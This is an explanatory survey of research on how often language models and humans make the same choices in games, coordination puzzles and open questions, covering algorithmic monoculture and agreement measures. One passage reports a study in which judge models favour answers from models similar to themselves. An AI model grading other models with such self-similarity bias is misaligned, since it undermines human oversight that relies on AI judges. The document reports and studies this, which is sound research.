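# How alike language models and humans decide when given the same dilemma

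## Identical dilemmas and the assumption that players decide independently

Large language models produce text by predicting what comes next, one piece at a time. Companies now use them to make decisions as well as to write. To learn how often two decision-makers make the same choice when they face the same problem and cannot talk to each other, researchers have given these models problems that economists and psychologists have long given to people, such as games with payoffs, puzzles about where to meet, and moral dilemmas.

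Two firms with similar jobs to fill may attract the same applicants and leave the screening to AI agents that run on the same language model. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) works through a similar case with assumed numbers. Half of the applicants are highly productive, and each firm has places for a quarter of the whole pool. Each agent can concentrate on either CVs or letters, which are equally informative but err independently. If one agent reads CVs and the other reads letters, 73% of each firm's recruits are highly productive. If both read the same documents, the figure is 69%, because the firms share one ranked list and have to go down to the middle of it to fill their places. Two separate lists would let each firm set a higher bar. Because the numbers are assumed, these percentages are weak evidence of the size of the effect in real labour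 markets, but the example shows that the loss can arise without any contact between the firms, because their agents concentrate on the same documents.

### Why two people count as independent

The standard theory of such situations goes back to *Non-Cooperative Games*, where Nash (1951) assumed that each participant acts independently, without collaborating or communicating with the others. His notion of equilibrium depends on this assumption. A set of strategies is in equilibrium if each player's strategy is the best available while everyone else's stays fixed. A player who thinks about switching therefore imagines changing only her own choice while everything else stays the same.

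The assumption that players decide independently is a fair approximation for two human recruiters. They may have gone to similar schools and picked up similar prejudices, but if one changes her mind about an applicant, the other does not change his.

Unlike people, programs are routinely copied, and different people may start copies of the same agent to act on their behalf, as Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) point out in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, add that even agents built on different models may behave alike because the models' training data overlaps. If a quirk of the model makes one firm's agent overrate a certain style of CV, the other firm's agent probably overrates it too. Evidential and causal decision theorists disagree about whether a player should then treat its own choice as evidence about the other's.

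### How a model produces a choice

A model's input is the prompt: the instructions, the description of the problem and whatever else the user or the surrounding software has put in. The model splits this text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes a score for every token that could come next. It then turns the scores into probabilities. If token i has score s(i), its probability is

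p(i) = exp(s(i)/T) / Σ exp(s(j)/T),

where the sum runs over all possible tokens and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

Suppose a model must answer "heads" or "tails", and at temperature 1 it gives heads a probability of 80% and tails 20%, a ratio of four to one. Halving the temperature squares the ratio, so heads rises to about 94%. Doubling the temperature takes the square root, so heads falls to about 67%. As the temperature approaches zero, the model always gives its most probable answer. Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Each token of the reasoning is also drawn at random, so two runs can diverge early and reach different conclusions, but at a given temperature the prompt still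 determines the probability of each final answer.

A copy is a separate run of the same model that shares no memory with other runs. Two copies have the same weights (the millions or billions of numbers set by training), so the same prompt gives them the same probabilities, but their random draws are separate. In the coin example, two copies would give the same answer 68% of the time at temperature 1, and always if the randomness were removed.

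Kundu and colleagues set a stricter standard for meeting "the exact same agent". The two agents must share a base model, the quantization (how coarsely the software rounds the weights to save memory), the orchestration (the program around the model that supplies its tools and manages its steps) and the prompt. Agents working for two real employers would rarely share all four, because each employer has its own job descriptions and house rules, and probably its own vendors. Their agents can therefore choose differently even when the base model is the same.

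### The games

Most of the experiments use a handful of games, the best known of which is the prisoner's dilemma. The table shows the payoffs that Conitzer and Oesterheld use, with yours first in each cell.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| You defect | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns one point more than cooperating whatever the other player does (4 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0). But if both players defect for this reason, each gets 1 instead of the 3 they would get if both cooperated. That makes the game a social dilemma, in which each player gains by acting selfishly but all do better if all cooperate. Two of the four possible outcomes require the players to choose differently. If the players were certain to choose alike, they could only get 3 each or 1 each, which is why similarity might matter so much here.

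The public goods game extends the dilemma to a group. In Kundu and colleagues' version, three players each hold one unit and decide whether to keep it or put it into a common pool. The pool grows by half and the players split it equally, so each unit contributed returns 0.5 to every player, including the contributor.

| Your payoff | No other contributes | One other contributes | Both others contribute |
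|---|---|---|---|
| You contribute | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| You keep your unit | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |

Keeping the unit is always worth 0.5 more, yet three contributors end up with 1.5 each and three keepers with 1.

In a pure coordination game there is no conflict at all. The players win if they match, and it makes no difference on what.

| | Other says heads | Other says tails |
|---|---|---|
| You say heads | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
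| You say tails | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The game that rewards choosing differently, which Ballestero and colleagues call coordinated divergence, reverses the payoffs, so each player gets one if their choices differ and zero if they match. The two hiring agents were playing this game without knowing it.

| | Other says heads | Other says tails |
|---|---|---|
| You say heads | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| You say tails | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

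With n options instead of two, a player who picks at random matches the other with probability 1/n and differs from it with probability (n − 1)/n. For the 26 letters of the alphabet, that is about 4% and 96%, so random choice makes diverging much easier than matching. Diverging is not easy for players who are alike and cannot randomise. Two copies of a model with the same prompt and no randomness make the same choice, so they get a perfect score in the coordination game and zero in the divergence game.

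Three other games appear occasionally. In the stag hunt, both players gain most by hunting a stag together, but either can hunt hare for a smaller, certain reward. In chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. The traveler's dilemma is a price war. In Kundu and colleagues' version, two sellers do best jointly at a price of 5, but each gains by slightly undercutting the other, and step-by-step reasoning leads both to a price of 2.

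### Focal points

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and win one point if they pull the same one. If the levers are identical, the strangers can do no better than match one time in ten. If the prize on one lever drops to 0.9, that lever becomes the best choice because it is the only one that both players can pick out. Guessing among the other nine is worth about 0.11 points on average.

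Real choices come with names, places and histories, and people use them. The economist Thomas Schelling collected the classic examples in *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960), beginning with a man who loses his wife in a department store. He can't simply predict where she will go, because she will go where she predicts he will go, and so on without end. They need a place so obvious that each is sure the other finds it obvious too. Schelling called such an option a focal point.

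He tried a series of puzzles on an informal sample. Asked to name heads or tails and match a partner, 36 people said heads and 6 said tails. Asked to write any positive number, two-fifths wrote 1. Told to meet a stranger in New York City, with no place or time given, more than half chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all of them chose noon. An option had to be unique as well as noticeable. On a map with one house and many crossroads, the eleven people who went to the house all met, while the four who preferred a crossroads went to four different ones.

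The samples were small, local and, as Schelling admitted, unscientific. In an interview with Aaron Steelman, *Thomas Schelling* (2005), he explained that many of his respondents were students at Yale in the 1950s, when most colleges in New England took only men or only women. Couples met in New York, where every train went to Grand Central and people waited at the information desk. Later students almost never gave that answer when he asked them the question. A focal point therefore depends on what a group of people has in common, and copies of a language model have far more in common than any class of students because they were trained on exactly the same text.

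### Algorithmic monoculture

Making the same choice helps two people who are trying to meet, but it can do harm in other settings. Algorithmic monoculture is a state in which many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms and so choose alike. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that it can lower the quality of decisions even when no shock or failure occurs. Earlier concern about monoculture had focused on such failures. It came from farming, where one pathogen can destroy a uniform crop, and computer security researchers had long used the same comparison.

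In their model, two firms each hire one person. Each firm ranks the candidates, either with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm that gives every user the same ranking. The firms then choose in random order, each hiring its highest-ranked candidate still available.

If the algorithm is exactly as accurate as a human and both firms use it, the firm that picks second gets the candidate ranked second. With a separate ranking, it would often get its own first choice, and under a condition that holds for several natural models of ranking errors, the candidate it gets would be better on average. So at equal accuracy, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm prefers its own evaluator. If the algorithm is just accurate enough to remove this preference, the firm does equally well with either method, but it still does better when its rival uses the less accurate human evaluator, because the rival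 then leaves better candidates behind. Both firms would therefore do better if both relied on humans. If the algorithm is slightly more accurate still, each firm will choose it regardless of what the other does, and both will end up worse off than if the algorithm didn't exist.

This proof shows that the harm can happen but doesn't establish how large it gets. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) gives a tight bound on the welfare lost in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare. The paper leaves open how much monoculture reduces welfare in several other models of it.

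In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) consider someone who applies to several banks or employers that all use the same model. If each had a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting her, and their errors were independent, three would all reject her less than 1% of the time. If they all make the same errors, all three reject her 20% of the time, so the second and third applications don't improve her chances.

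### Similar, correlated and coordinated choices

People often run together three different things when they say that two decision-makers "choose alike".

Two parties behave similarly if they have the same tendencies. Their behaviour is correlated if knowing one party's choice helps predict the other's better than their general tendencies alone would. If two respondents both say yes to all of a hundred yes-or-no questions, they agree on everything, but one's answers don't help predict the other's, which were always going to be yes. If both say yes to the same fifty questions and no to the other fifty, they still agree on everything, but each answer now helps predict the other respondent's answer to the same question.

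Copies of a model complicate the independence assumption a little. Once the prompt and the model's probabilities are known, two copies sample their answers separately, and knowing one answer doesn't help predict the other. Their answers are correlated across many prompts, or for an observer who doesn't know the probabilities and learns about them from the first copy's answer. Cohen and colleagues make a related distinction between errors. Some come from the training data. If a rare group of qualified applicants is missing from it, every model trained on that data may reject them, and repeating the training will not help much. Other errors come from the randomness of a particular training run, and a new run may well correct them.

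Deliberate coordination also requires each party to choose as it does in order to match the other, or to avoid it. Abitbol (2009), in *An Experiment on Intercultural Tacit Coordination*, explains the terms Mehta and colleagues introduced for this in 1994. An option has primary salience if it comes to mind first, so people with a shared background will often match on it without meaning to. It has secondary salience if a player picks it because she expects it to come to the other's mind. It has Schelling salience if it follows from a rule that would lead both players to the same choice if both applied it, such as "take the only one of its kind". Ballestero and colleagues apply the idea to machines. In their terms, primary algorithmic monoculture is the similarity that exists without any incentive, and strategic algorithmic monoculture is the adjustments that agents make when they are rewarded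 for matching or differing.

This distinction caused trouble when Kundu and colleagues first told models that they were "X% similar" to an opponent. Some models took this as the chance that the two answers were correlated, others took it as the chance that both came from the same distribution, and still others speculated about style or values. Those readings call for different decisions, so the researchers had to rewrite the prompt.

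Experiments on agreement compare copies of the same model, different models, and models with humans. Copies have the same weights, so only the prompt and random draws can make their answers differ. Different models may belong to one family, which a single developer built from related weights or training recipes, or they may come from rival developers and share little beyond overlapping training text and similar methods. Models and humans don't share weights or training methods, but they do share what people have written down. All three comparisons need a human baseline. For example, 36 of Schelling's 42 respondents said "heads", so two copies both saying it is weak evidence that they are unusually alike.

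## How agreement between decision-makers is measured

To judge whether two decision-makers are unusually alike, researchers need to know how often they give the same answer and how often they would do so if they were not unusually alike. The first number is easy to define, but researchers disagree about how to define the second.

### The agreement rate

The agreement rate is the probability that two independent decision-makers give the same answer to the same question. Suppose one party gives answer r with probability p(r) and the other with probability q(r). They answer separately, so the chance that both give r is p(r) × q(r). Adding this up over all possible answers gives

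A = Σ p(r) q(r).

This sum is the inner product of the two answer distributions. Two copies of a model with the same prompt have the same distribution, so their self-agreement is Σ p(r)².

Researchers usually can't see these probabilities and have to estimate them from samples. If m(r) of N answers from one group and k(r) of K answers from another group are r, Ballestero and colleagues estimate the agreement rate as

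A = Σ (m(r)/N) × (k(r)/K).

Agreement within a single group is the share of pairs of different respondents who gave the same answer. The formula is Σ m(r)(m(r) − 1) / (N(N − 1)), where m(r) is the number of respondents who gave answer r and N is the size of the group. For Schelling's coin question, 36 respondents gave one answer and 6 gave the other, so agreement is (36 × 35 + 6 × 5) / (42 × 41), or about 75%.

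In a pure coordination game, the expected payoff is A, the probability of a match. Schelling's respondents would have earned 0.75 points on average. In the game that rewards choosing differently, the expected payoff is 1 − A.

The agreement rate can be higher for two different distributions than for two identical ones, so it does not measure how similar they are. If a model outputs heads 60% of the time and tails otherwise, two copies of it agree 52% of the time (0.36 + 0.16). The same model agrees 60% of the time with a decision-maker that always chooses heads. Agreement is high only when both distributions put most of their probability on the same answer.

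Raw rates are also hard to compare across questions with different numbers of options, so *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the rate by the number of options, m. Random choice then scores 1 on every question, and perfect agreement scores m.

Measuring agreement requires judging whether two answers are the same. This is trivial when the answers are "cooperate" and "defect", but it can be very hard in free text. Kayser-Bril (2025), in *Are all LLMs the same?*, points out that a line about the first atomic bomb used in warfare and a line about the Enola Gay taking off for Hiroshima refer to the same event in almost entirely different words. He asked models from three companies for lists of 200 events in world history and compared only the dates. On average, two ChatGPT lists shared 18% of their events, and a ChatGPT list and a Gemini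 list shared 14%. The test was small and informal, and a different rule for matching events would have given different numbers. Ballestero and colleagues asked open questions such as "name a city". Before counting matches, they corrected the spelling by hand and then had a language model merge plurals, acronyms and alternative names.

### Agreement beyond chance

If two models each cooperate in 90% of a long list of social dilemmas, and their exceptions are independent, both cooperate in 81% of the dilemmas and both defect in 1%, so they agree 82% of the time. Any two decision-makers that cooperate this often would agree as much by chance, so the high agreement isn't evidence that the models decide alike.

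Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960 for comparing human raters, corrects for this. It is

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where the expected agreement is what the two parties' overall answer frequencies would produce by themselves. Here observed and expected agreement are both 82%, so kappa is 0. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a negative value means that the parties agree less often than their frequencies would predict.

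Now suppose that the other player has a record of cooperating in half of the dilemmas and a record of cheating in the other half, and that both models cooperate 90% of the time in the first half and 10% of the time in the second. They still agree 82% of the time within each half. But each model now cooperates 50% of the time overall, so the agreement expected by chance falls to 50% and kappa rises to (0.82 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.64. The agreement rate is the same as before, but now one model's choice helps predict the other's.

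*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the second party copies the first party's answer with some fixed probability, and otherwise draws at random from the same overall frequencies, kappa equals the probability of copying. The two models in the second example behave as if one had copied 64% of its answers from the other, although neither has seen the other's answers and both are reacting to the same feature of the dilemmas.

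Kappa is a poor measure of agreement when the answers hardly vary. If both parties always cooperate, the expected agreement is 100% and the formula divides zero by zero. If only one of them always cooperates, kappa is 0 however often the other does. Klein and colleagues prove this for classifiers that are always right, and the same algebra applies to choices. This is a problem for experiments on social dilemmas, because kappa can't measure how closely a model matches humans if the model cooperates in every game.

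Correcting for chance similarity can change a result substantially. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026), a study of tool-using agents, compared the sequences of actions that agents took when they received the same task in different languages. There were only five kinds of action, so even sequences from unrelated tasks looked alike. The researchers measured this baseline similarity by shuffling the tasks and comparing the mismatched sequences. For a single model, it ranged from 0.31 on one benchmark to 0.95 on another. When the language changed, agents appeared to keep 71–73% of their behaviour before the correction and 15–18% after it.

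### Copies that match without predicting each other

If a model cooperates with probability 0.7 in a game, two copies choosing independently will agree 58% of the time (0.49 + 0.09). But someone who already knows that probability can't predict one copy's choice any better by seeing the other's, so kappa on this question is 0 even though both are the same model.

An observer who doesn't know how likely a model is to cooperate can learn about one copy's choice by seeing another's. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that the model cooperates 90% of the time or 50% of the time. Before seeing either copy choose, she should put the chance that each cooperates at 70%. If she sees one cooperate, the 90% rate becomes more credible, and she should raise her estimate for the other to 76%. If she sees it defect, she should lower her estimate to 57%. A model that can't tell in advance what it will do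 is in much the same position with respect to its copies.

The copies' choices are correlated across questions only if the model's tendencies differ from one question to another, as in the second kappa example. Running one prompt a thousand times can therefore measure self-agreement very precisely, but measuring correlation requires many different prompts.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) prove in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that, however strongly a group of models' right and wrong answers are correlated, there is always a hidden variable that makes the answers independent once its value is known. Anyone can therefore explain away any correlation by allowing a rich enough hidden cause. Calling two models "independent" or "too alike" means little until the researcher has said which causes count as an acceptable explanation for the correlation.

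### Agreement on wrong answers

On questions with a correct answer, the most obvious reason for two models to agree is that both know it. Two models that are each right 90% of the time must agree on at least 80% of questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) therefore looks only at questions that both models get wrong, and counts how often they choose the same wrong option. If models picked wrong options at random, they would match one time in three on four-option questions, and 12.7% of the time on a leaderboard where most questions had ten options. Actual pairs of models matched much more often than chance in both cases.

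A baseline that assumes random errors underestimates how often decision-makers will make the same mistake, because some wrong options are much more tempting than others. A trick question can lead two quite different models, or two people, to the same wrong answer. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, account for this by using other models to estimate how tempting each wrong answer is. They ran 38 models five times on every question. For each pair of models, they calculated how often wrong answers from the remaining 36 match on the same question.

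They also count cases in which only one of the two models is wrong, since a second model is useful as a check when it doesn't repeat the first one's mistake. If each model is wrong 40% of the time, independently, then both are wrong in 25% of the cases where at least one is (0.16 / 0.64). If other models' wrong answers coincide 60% of the time, the pair is expected to make the same mistake in 15% of those cases. With the one-in-three baseline, the expected rate would be about 8%, and the same pair would look more alike than it should. The stricter baseline hides anything all 38 models have in common, so a score of zero means that a pair is no more alike than models in general, which may still be very alike.

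### A measure based on probabilities

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures agreement using the probabilities that models assign to the options, not just their final answers. In the paper's example, one model puts 49% on the first of two options and another puts 51%, so their top answers differ even though their probabilities are nearly identical. If one model instead puts 99% on the first option and the other puts 51%, their top answers match despite very different probabilities.

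Their measure has the same form as kappa. The observed agreement is the agreement rate defined above, Σ p(o) q(o) over the options o, averaged over all questions. The expected agreement comes from two imaginary models that have the same accuracy as the real ones but are otherwise unrelated. If the real models put average probabilities a and b on the correct option, and each question has k options, it is

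ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) / (k − 1).

The first term is the chance that both are right. The second is the chance that both are wrong and happen to pick the same option, assuming errors spread evenly over the wrong options.

Goel and colleagues give an example with two questions, each with two options. The first model puts 90% and 80% on the first option, and the second model puts 70% and 60% on it. The first option is correct on one question and wrong on the other. Error consistency, an older measure, records only whether both models were right or both were wrong, and gives a perfect 1. The observed agreement is 0.61 and the expected agreement is about 0.505, so their new measure gives 0.21.

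Like kappa, this measure can give a low score to two identical models. If both put 70% probability on the correct option of every two-option question, their observed and expected agreement are both 58%, so they score 0. The score measures whether the models' probabilities vary together from question to question, and in this case they are constant.

Goel and colleagues used the measure to study models that grade other models. Nine judge models marked free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 hard exam questions, without seeing the correct answers. The same models had also answered the questions in multiple-choice form, and the researchers used those answers to calculate each model's true accuracy and its similarity to each judge. Judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the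 smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

Part of that correlation arises because models similar to a judge tend to be accurate. With accuracy held constant, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 for all nine judges. That is good evidence that judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves, at least among the open-weight models of 2024 that the researchers used. But the researchers didn't vary a model's similarity to a judge and measure the effect on its scores, so they can't rule out a third factor.

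Goel and colleagues also found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same band. The trend held within individual subject areas and was stronger in models trained to follow instructions.

Jo and colleagues dispute how to interpret results like this one. If two models both succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones, they will agree more than their accuracy predicts, even if they have nothing else in common. Jo and colleagues therefore added each question's difficulty to the baseline, estimating it from all the models' answers. On a leaderboard of 72 models, this removed most of the excess agreement, and some pairs agreed slightly less than the new baseline predicted. Goel and colleagues had used a simpler check for difficulty and found models only slightly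 more similar on harder questions.

A second experiment by Jo and colleagues shows that adjusting for question difficulty can also hide similarity between models. When they estimated difficulty from OpenAI's models alone, those models no longer seemed alike at all, because any question they all got wrong counted as hard. The similarity reappeared as they added other developers' models. So if every model on a leaderboard shares a weakness, researchers using this method will mistake that weakness for question difficulty. On a larger and more varied leaderboard of 451 models, clusters by developer remained after the adjustment, and Jo and colleagues conclude that some of the excess similarity there is real. They advise researchers to decide in advance which sources of agreement the baseline should account for, and to report results under several baselines.

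Social and moral dilemmas have no answer key, so none of these error measures applies to them directly. Kappa still applies, as does a comparison with people who faced the same dilemma.

### Distance from a human distribution

To compare a model with a human sample, researchers often ask whether the whole spread of answers is similar. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026), on simulating opinion surveys, uses two standard distances. The total variation distance is

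TVD = ½ Σ |h(r) − m(r)|,

where h(r) and m(r) are the shares of humans and of model runs that give answer r. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no answer in common. It can be read as the share of the model's answers that would have to change to reproduce the human pattern.

This distance ignores how far apart the answers are, which matters on a scale. If every human chooses 5 on a five-point scale, a model that always chooses 4 and a model that always chooses 1 are both at distance 1. The Wasserstein distance multiplies each share of answers by the number of steps it has to move to match the human answers, so the first model is at distance 1 and the second at distance 4.

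Whether a distance of 0.2 is good depends on how predictable people are. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark of how well models simulate human answers, compares the model's distance from those answers with that of a baseline that gives every option equal probability. A positive score means that the model is closer to the human answers than the baseline is.

*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) uses a measure called MAUVE to compare free text, which has no list of options to count. MAUVE sorts human and model texts into clusters of similar texts, then compares what share of the human texts and what share of the model texts fall into each cluster. A model can lose points by writing things people wouldn't write or by leaving out things they would, so it can't get a high score by producing only the most typical human text.

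### When the commonest answer beats a real human

The best-known comparison of chatbots with people in games rewards a model for giving only the most typical answer. In *A Turing Test*, Mei, Xie and colleagues (2023) drew one action at random from a chatbot's answers and one from a large human sample, and the action more common among humans won. As a benchmark, they also compared pairs of human actions in the same way. On average across the games, GPT-4 won 45% of its comparisons and lost 31%, so its actions seemed more typical of humans than those of a randomly chosen person.

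When two actions are compared by how common they are among people, the most common action beats every rarer one and ties with itself. A program that always chooses it will therefore beat or equal real people, who sometimes do unusual things. Mei and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, and Liang (2025) warns in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* that this strategy gives the highest possible score.

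In the prisoner's dilemma, 45.12% of the human sample cooperated and 54.88% defected, while GPT-4 cooperated 91.67% of the time. The table also includes an imaginary program that always defects.

| Player | Cooperates | Wins | Ties | Loses | TVD from humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random human | 45% | 25% | 50% | 25% | 0 |
| GPT-4 | 92% | 4% | 46% | 50% | 0.47 |
| Always defects | 0% | 45% | 55% | 0% | 0.45 |

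The program never loses, but it is almost as far from the human distribution as GPT-4 is. With two options, a tie means that both players chose the same action, so the "Ties" column is also the agreement rate with a random human. This rate has the same flaw, since the program agrees with people more often than people agree with each other.

Mei and colleagues note that an interrogator who also knew how the chatbot tends to play would pick it out more often. They also partly defend comparing the chatbot's narrow spread of answers with the wider human one. Their human data contain mostly one answer per person, while the chatbot's answers all come from a single system, and one person asked thirty times might not vary much either. Liang replies that a narrow spread is acceptable if the model is supposed to represent one typical person, but that a model representing a population has to get the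 spread right too.

The second comparison is the relevant one when many people delegate decisions to one model. A thousand human recruiters judge applications with different habits, whereas a thousand copies of a model differ only in their prompts and random draws.

### What each measure can and cannot show

| Measure | Can show | Cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | How often two parties match, and what they would earn in a coordination game | Whether the match is surprising |
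| Cohen's kappa | Whether choices move together from question to question | Anything useful if one party never varies |
| Agreement on wrong answers | Likeness that knowing the right answer can't explain | Likeness in dilemmas without a right answer |
| Goel and colleagues' measure | Likeness in how models weigh the options | Why they are alike, or how alike their free text is |
| Total variation and Wasserstein distance | Whether a model reproduces the human spread of answers | Whether two particular parties will match |
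| Mei and colleagues' test | Whether a model's actions are common among people | Whether a model varies as people do |

All of these measures can mislead if researchers don't account for the order of the options. Two models that default to the first option will always match if they see the same list, but will match only as often as chance predicts if each sees its own random order. Aharon and colleagues asked each question 30 times in each of three random orders. They found that GPT-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, often reasoned at length and then chose the first option. Ballestero and colleagues avoided the problem by asking open questions. Neither approach suits every study. Two hiring agents that default to the first option will agree in practice if they read the same form, so a researcher studying those agents should keep the order the same.

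How researchers count refusals can change the measured agreement a lot. For example, a model might lean towards option A 60% of the time and option B 40% of the time, but decline to answer in half of the cases where it leans towards B. If the researcher drops the refusals, A makes up 75% of the remaining answers and self-agreement is 62.5%. If refusals count as a separate answer, self-agreement is 44%. In Ballestero and colleagues' experiment, only about 2% of responses were unusable, too few to matter much. A study of moral dilemmas in which a model often declines to choose should report both figures.

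Small samples can inflate both agreement rates and measured distances. Suppose a model picks letters of the alphabet at random and a researcher collects 50 answers. If she includes the pairs that match an answer with itself, she will on average get an agreement rate of 5.8% when the true rate is 3.8%. With 30 runs per game, the number Mei and colleagues used, a model that cooperates half the time will appear on average to be about 7 percentage points away from a population in which half the people cooperate. *SimBench* has the same problem with its human data, because answers from narrowly defined groups of people are few and noisy.

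Estimating kappa precisely takes even more data. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, the 95% confidence interval was still about 0.2 wide after 400 trials, and wider for decision-makers that were nearly always right or nearly always wrong. When they reanalysed published comparisons of image-recognition models with people, they confirmed the gap between humans and machines but could not confirm many of the reported differences between models.

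Counting every answer or every pair as independent evidence makes results look more certain than they are. One person's answers to twelve questions are related, so Ballestero and colleagues dropped the significance test they had planned and resampled whole participants instead. Tieman and Markou's 38 models form 703 pairs, but each model appears in 37 of them. Because one odd model can distort 37 results, they resampled models rather than pairs.

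## Matching and avoiding each other without communication

In *The Nature of Salience*, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994) tested whether people match deliberately or just happen to think of the same answer first. They asked some people just to pick an answer and rewarded others for matching a partner. The rewarded group matched more often, so they were doing more than naming the first thing that came to mind.

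Ballestero and colleagues made the same comparison with both people and language models, and added a condition that rewards players for giving different answers.

### Twelve questions under three conditions

Each question was an open request to name any city, professional athlete, car manufacturer, colour, disease, flower, food, geometric shape, letter, month, positive number or character trait. The researchers recruited 301 adults in the United States online in November 2025 and randomly assigned each to one condition. Everyone received $1 and could earn another $1. In the matching condition, people earned it if they and a randomly chosen partner gave the same answer to one question. In the differing condition, they earned it if the two answers differed. In the picking condition, a coin toss decided whether they earned it, provided that all their answers were valid.

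The 16 models came from seven developers and ranged from a small DeepSeek model to Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all well behind the strongest models of late 2026. Each model answered every question in 50 separate runs per condition. In the matching and differing conditions, the prompt described a reward that depended on both the model's answer and the answer of another language model given the same question.

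| Agreement rate | Just pick | Match the other | Differ from the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Pairs drawn from all the models | 36% | 52% | 8% |

The first column measures primary monoculture, which is agreement when nothing depends on it. The changes from that column to the others measure strategic monoculture. Models and people both adjusted in the right direction, but the models started from a much higher level of agreement, which helped them when they had to match and hurt them when they had to differ.

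For all 16 models, copies of the same model gave the same answer more often than people did, in every condition. But the models responded very differently to the incentives. Copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same answer 61% of the time when just picking, 85% when the prompt rewarded matching and 12% when it rewarded differing. For Gemma 3 27B, the rate was 92% or 93% in every condition. Copies of Claude 4 Sonnet matched less often when the prompt rewarded matching (79%) than when it didn't (89%).

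A design flaw may help explain that last result. The matching and differing prompts told the model to think thoroughly, but the picking prompt did not, so the extra thinking could account for part of any difference between conditions. Ballestero and colleagues therefore repeated the picking condition with that instruction added, using the 14 models still available. Agreement fell from 57% to 45% between copies and from 35% to 26% across all pairs.

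Against this fairer baseline, the reward for matching raised agreement between copies of those 14 models by about 28 percentage points, not 16, and the reward for differing lowered it by about 19 points, not 31. The original comparison therefore understated how much the models adjusted to match and overstated how much they adjusted to differ. Even the lower baseline figures are well above the human 14%.

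### How alike models are when nothing is at stake

Twelve questions are a narrow basis for a claim about baseline agreement, and the models in that experiment are getting old. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) covers far more questions and models. The first version, from July 2026, tested 44 models. The current version tests 105, including GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and asks each model 96 questions, eight times each. Nearly all the questions have the form "Name a tree. Reply with one word only."

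Oak made up 95% of the answers to that question. Hammer made up 95% of the answers for tools, rose 92% for flowers and carrot 92% for vegetables. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of the total. When the prompt was just to pick a word, 46% of the answers were "serendipity". Other categories had no strong favourite. Honesty, the most common answer for virtues, made up only 23%.

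Answers from the 87 models built by the larger developers were slightly more concentrated than those of the whole group, so small or unusual models don't explain the pattern. Models also don't simply give the most common word. "Potato" is more frequent than "carrot" in ordinary text but made up only 4 of 828 vegetable answers. The one-word format matters little when one answer is a strong favourite. Oak still led with 95% when Parikh dropped the length limit.

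Parikh compared the models with people using published norms that record the first example people gave when they listed members of a category. In 18 of 20 shared categories, the models' answers were more concentrated than people's. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of people's first answers. Oak was the first tree for 31% of people, so two randomly drawn human answers would both be "oak" about 10% of the time, compared with about 90% for two model answers.

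The comparison isn't a matched experiment. The people were American undergraduates who, around 2004, listed as many examples as they could, whereas the models answered a single question. But a broader human sample would probably have varied more, which would widen the gap. One of the exceptions is easy to explain. When asked for a country, 66% of the students named their own, the United States. The models, which have no home country, named it twice in 820 answers.

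Parikh's results on reasoning seem to conflict with the effect of asking for thought in Ballestero and colleagues' experiment. Of the 25 models Parikh tested whose reasoning mode users can switch off, 22 gave more conventional answers with it on. With reasoning on, their answers were on average about one and a half times as common among the other models' answers. But Parikh switched a trained reasoning mode on and off in recent models, while Ballestero and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt of older ones, several of which had no such mode. Parikh also measured how close a model's answers were to the whole group's, not agreement between copies. Together, the results don't support a general rule that thinking makes models more or less alike.

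### Matching on purpose

Rewarding models for matching left their most common answer unchanged on some questions but changed it on others, which would not happen if they matched only because they share defaults. The table gives the most common answer in each group and its share, from Ballestero and colleagues' data.

| Question | People, picking | People, matching | Models, picking | Models, matching |
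|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | Paris, 14% | New York, 50% | Tokyo, 45% | Paris, 53% |
| Car manufacturer | Ford, 29% | Ford, 47% | Toyota, 92% | Toyota, 98% |
| Positive number | 2, 20% | 2, 33% | 7, 37% | 1, 79% |
| Letter | A, 42% | A, 73% | A, 27% | E, 50% |
| Month | April, 12% | November, 36% | January, 23% | January, 51% |
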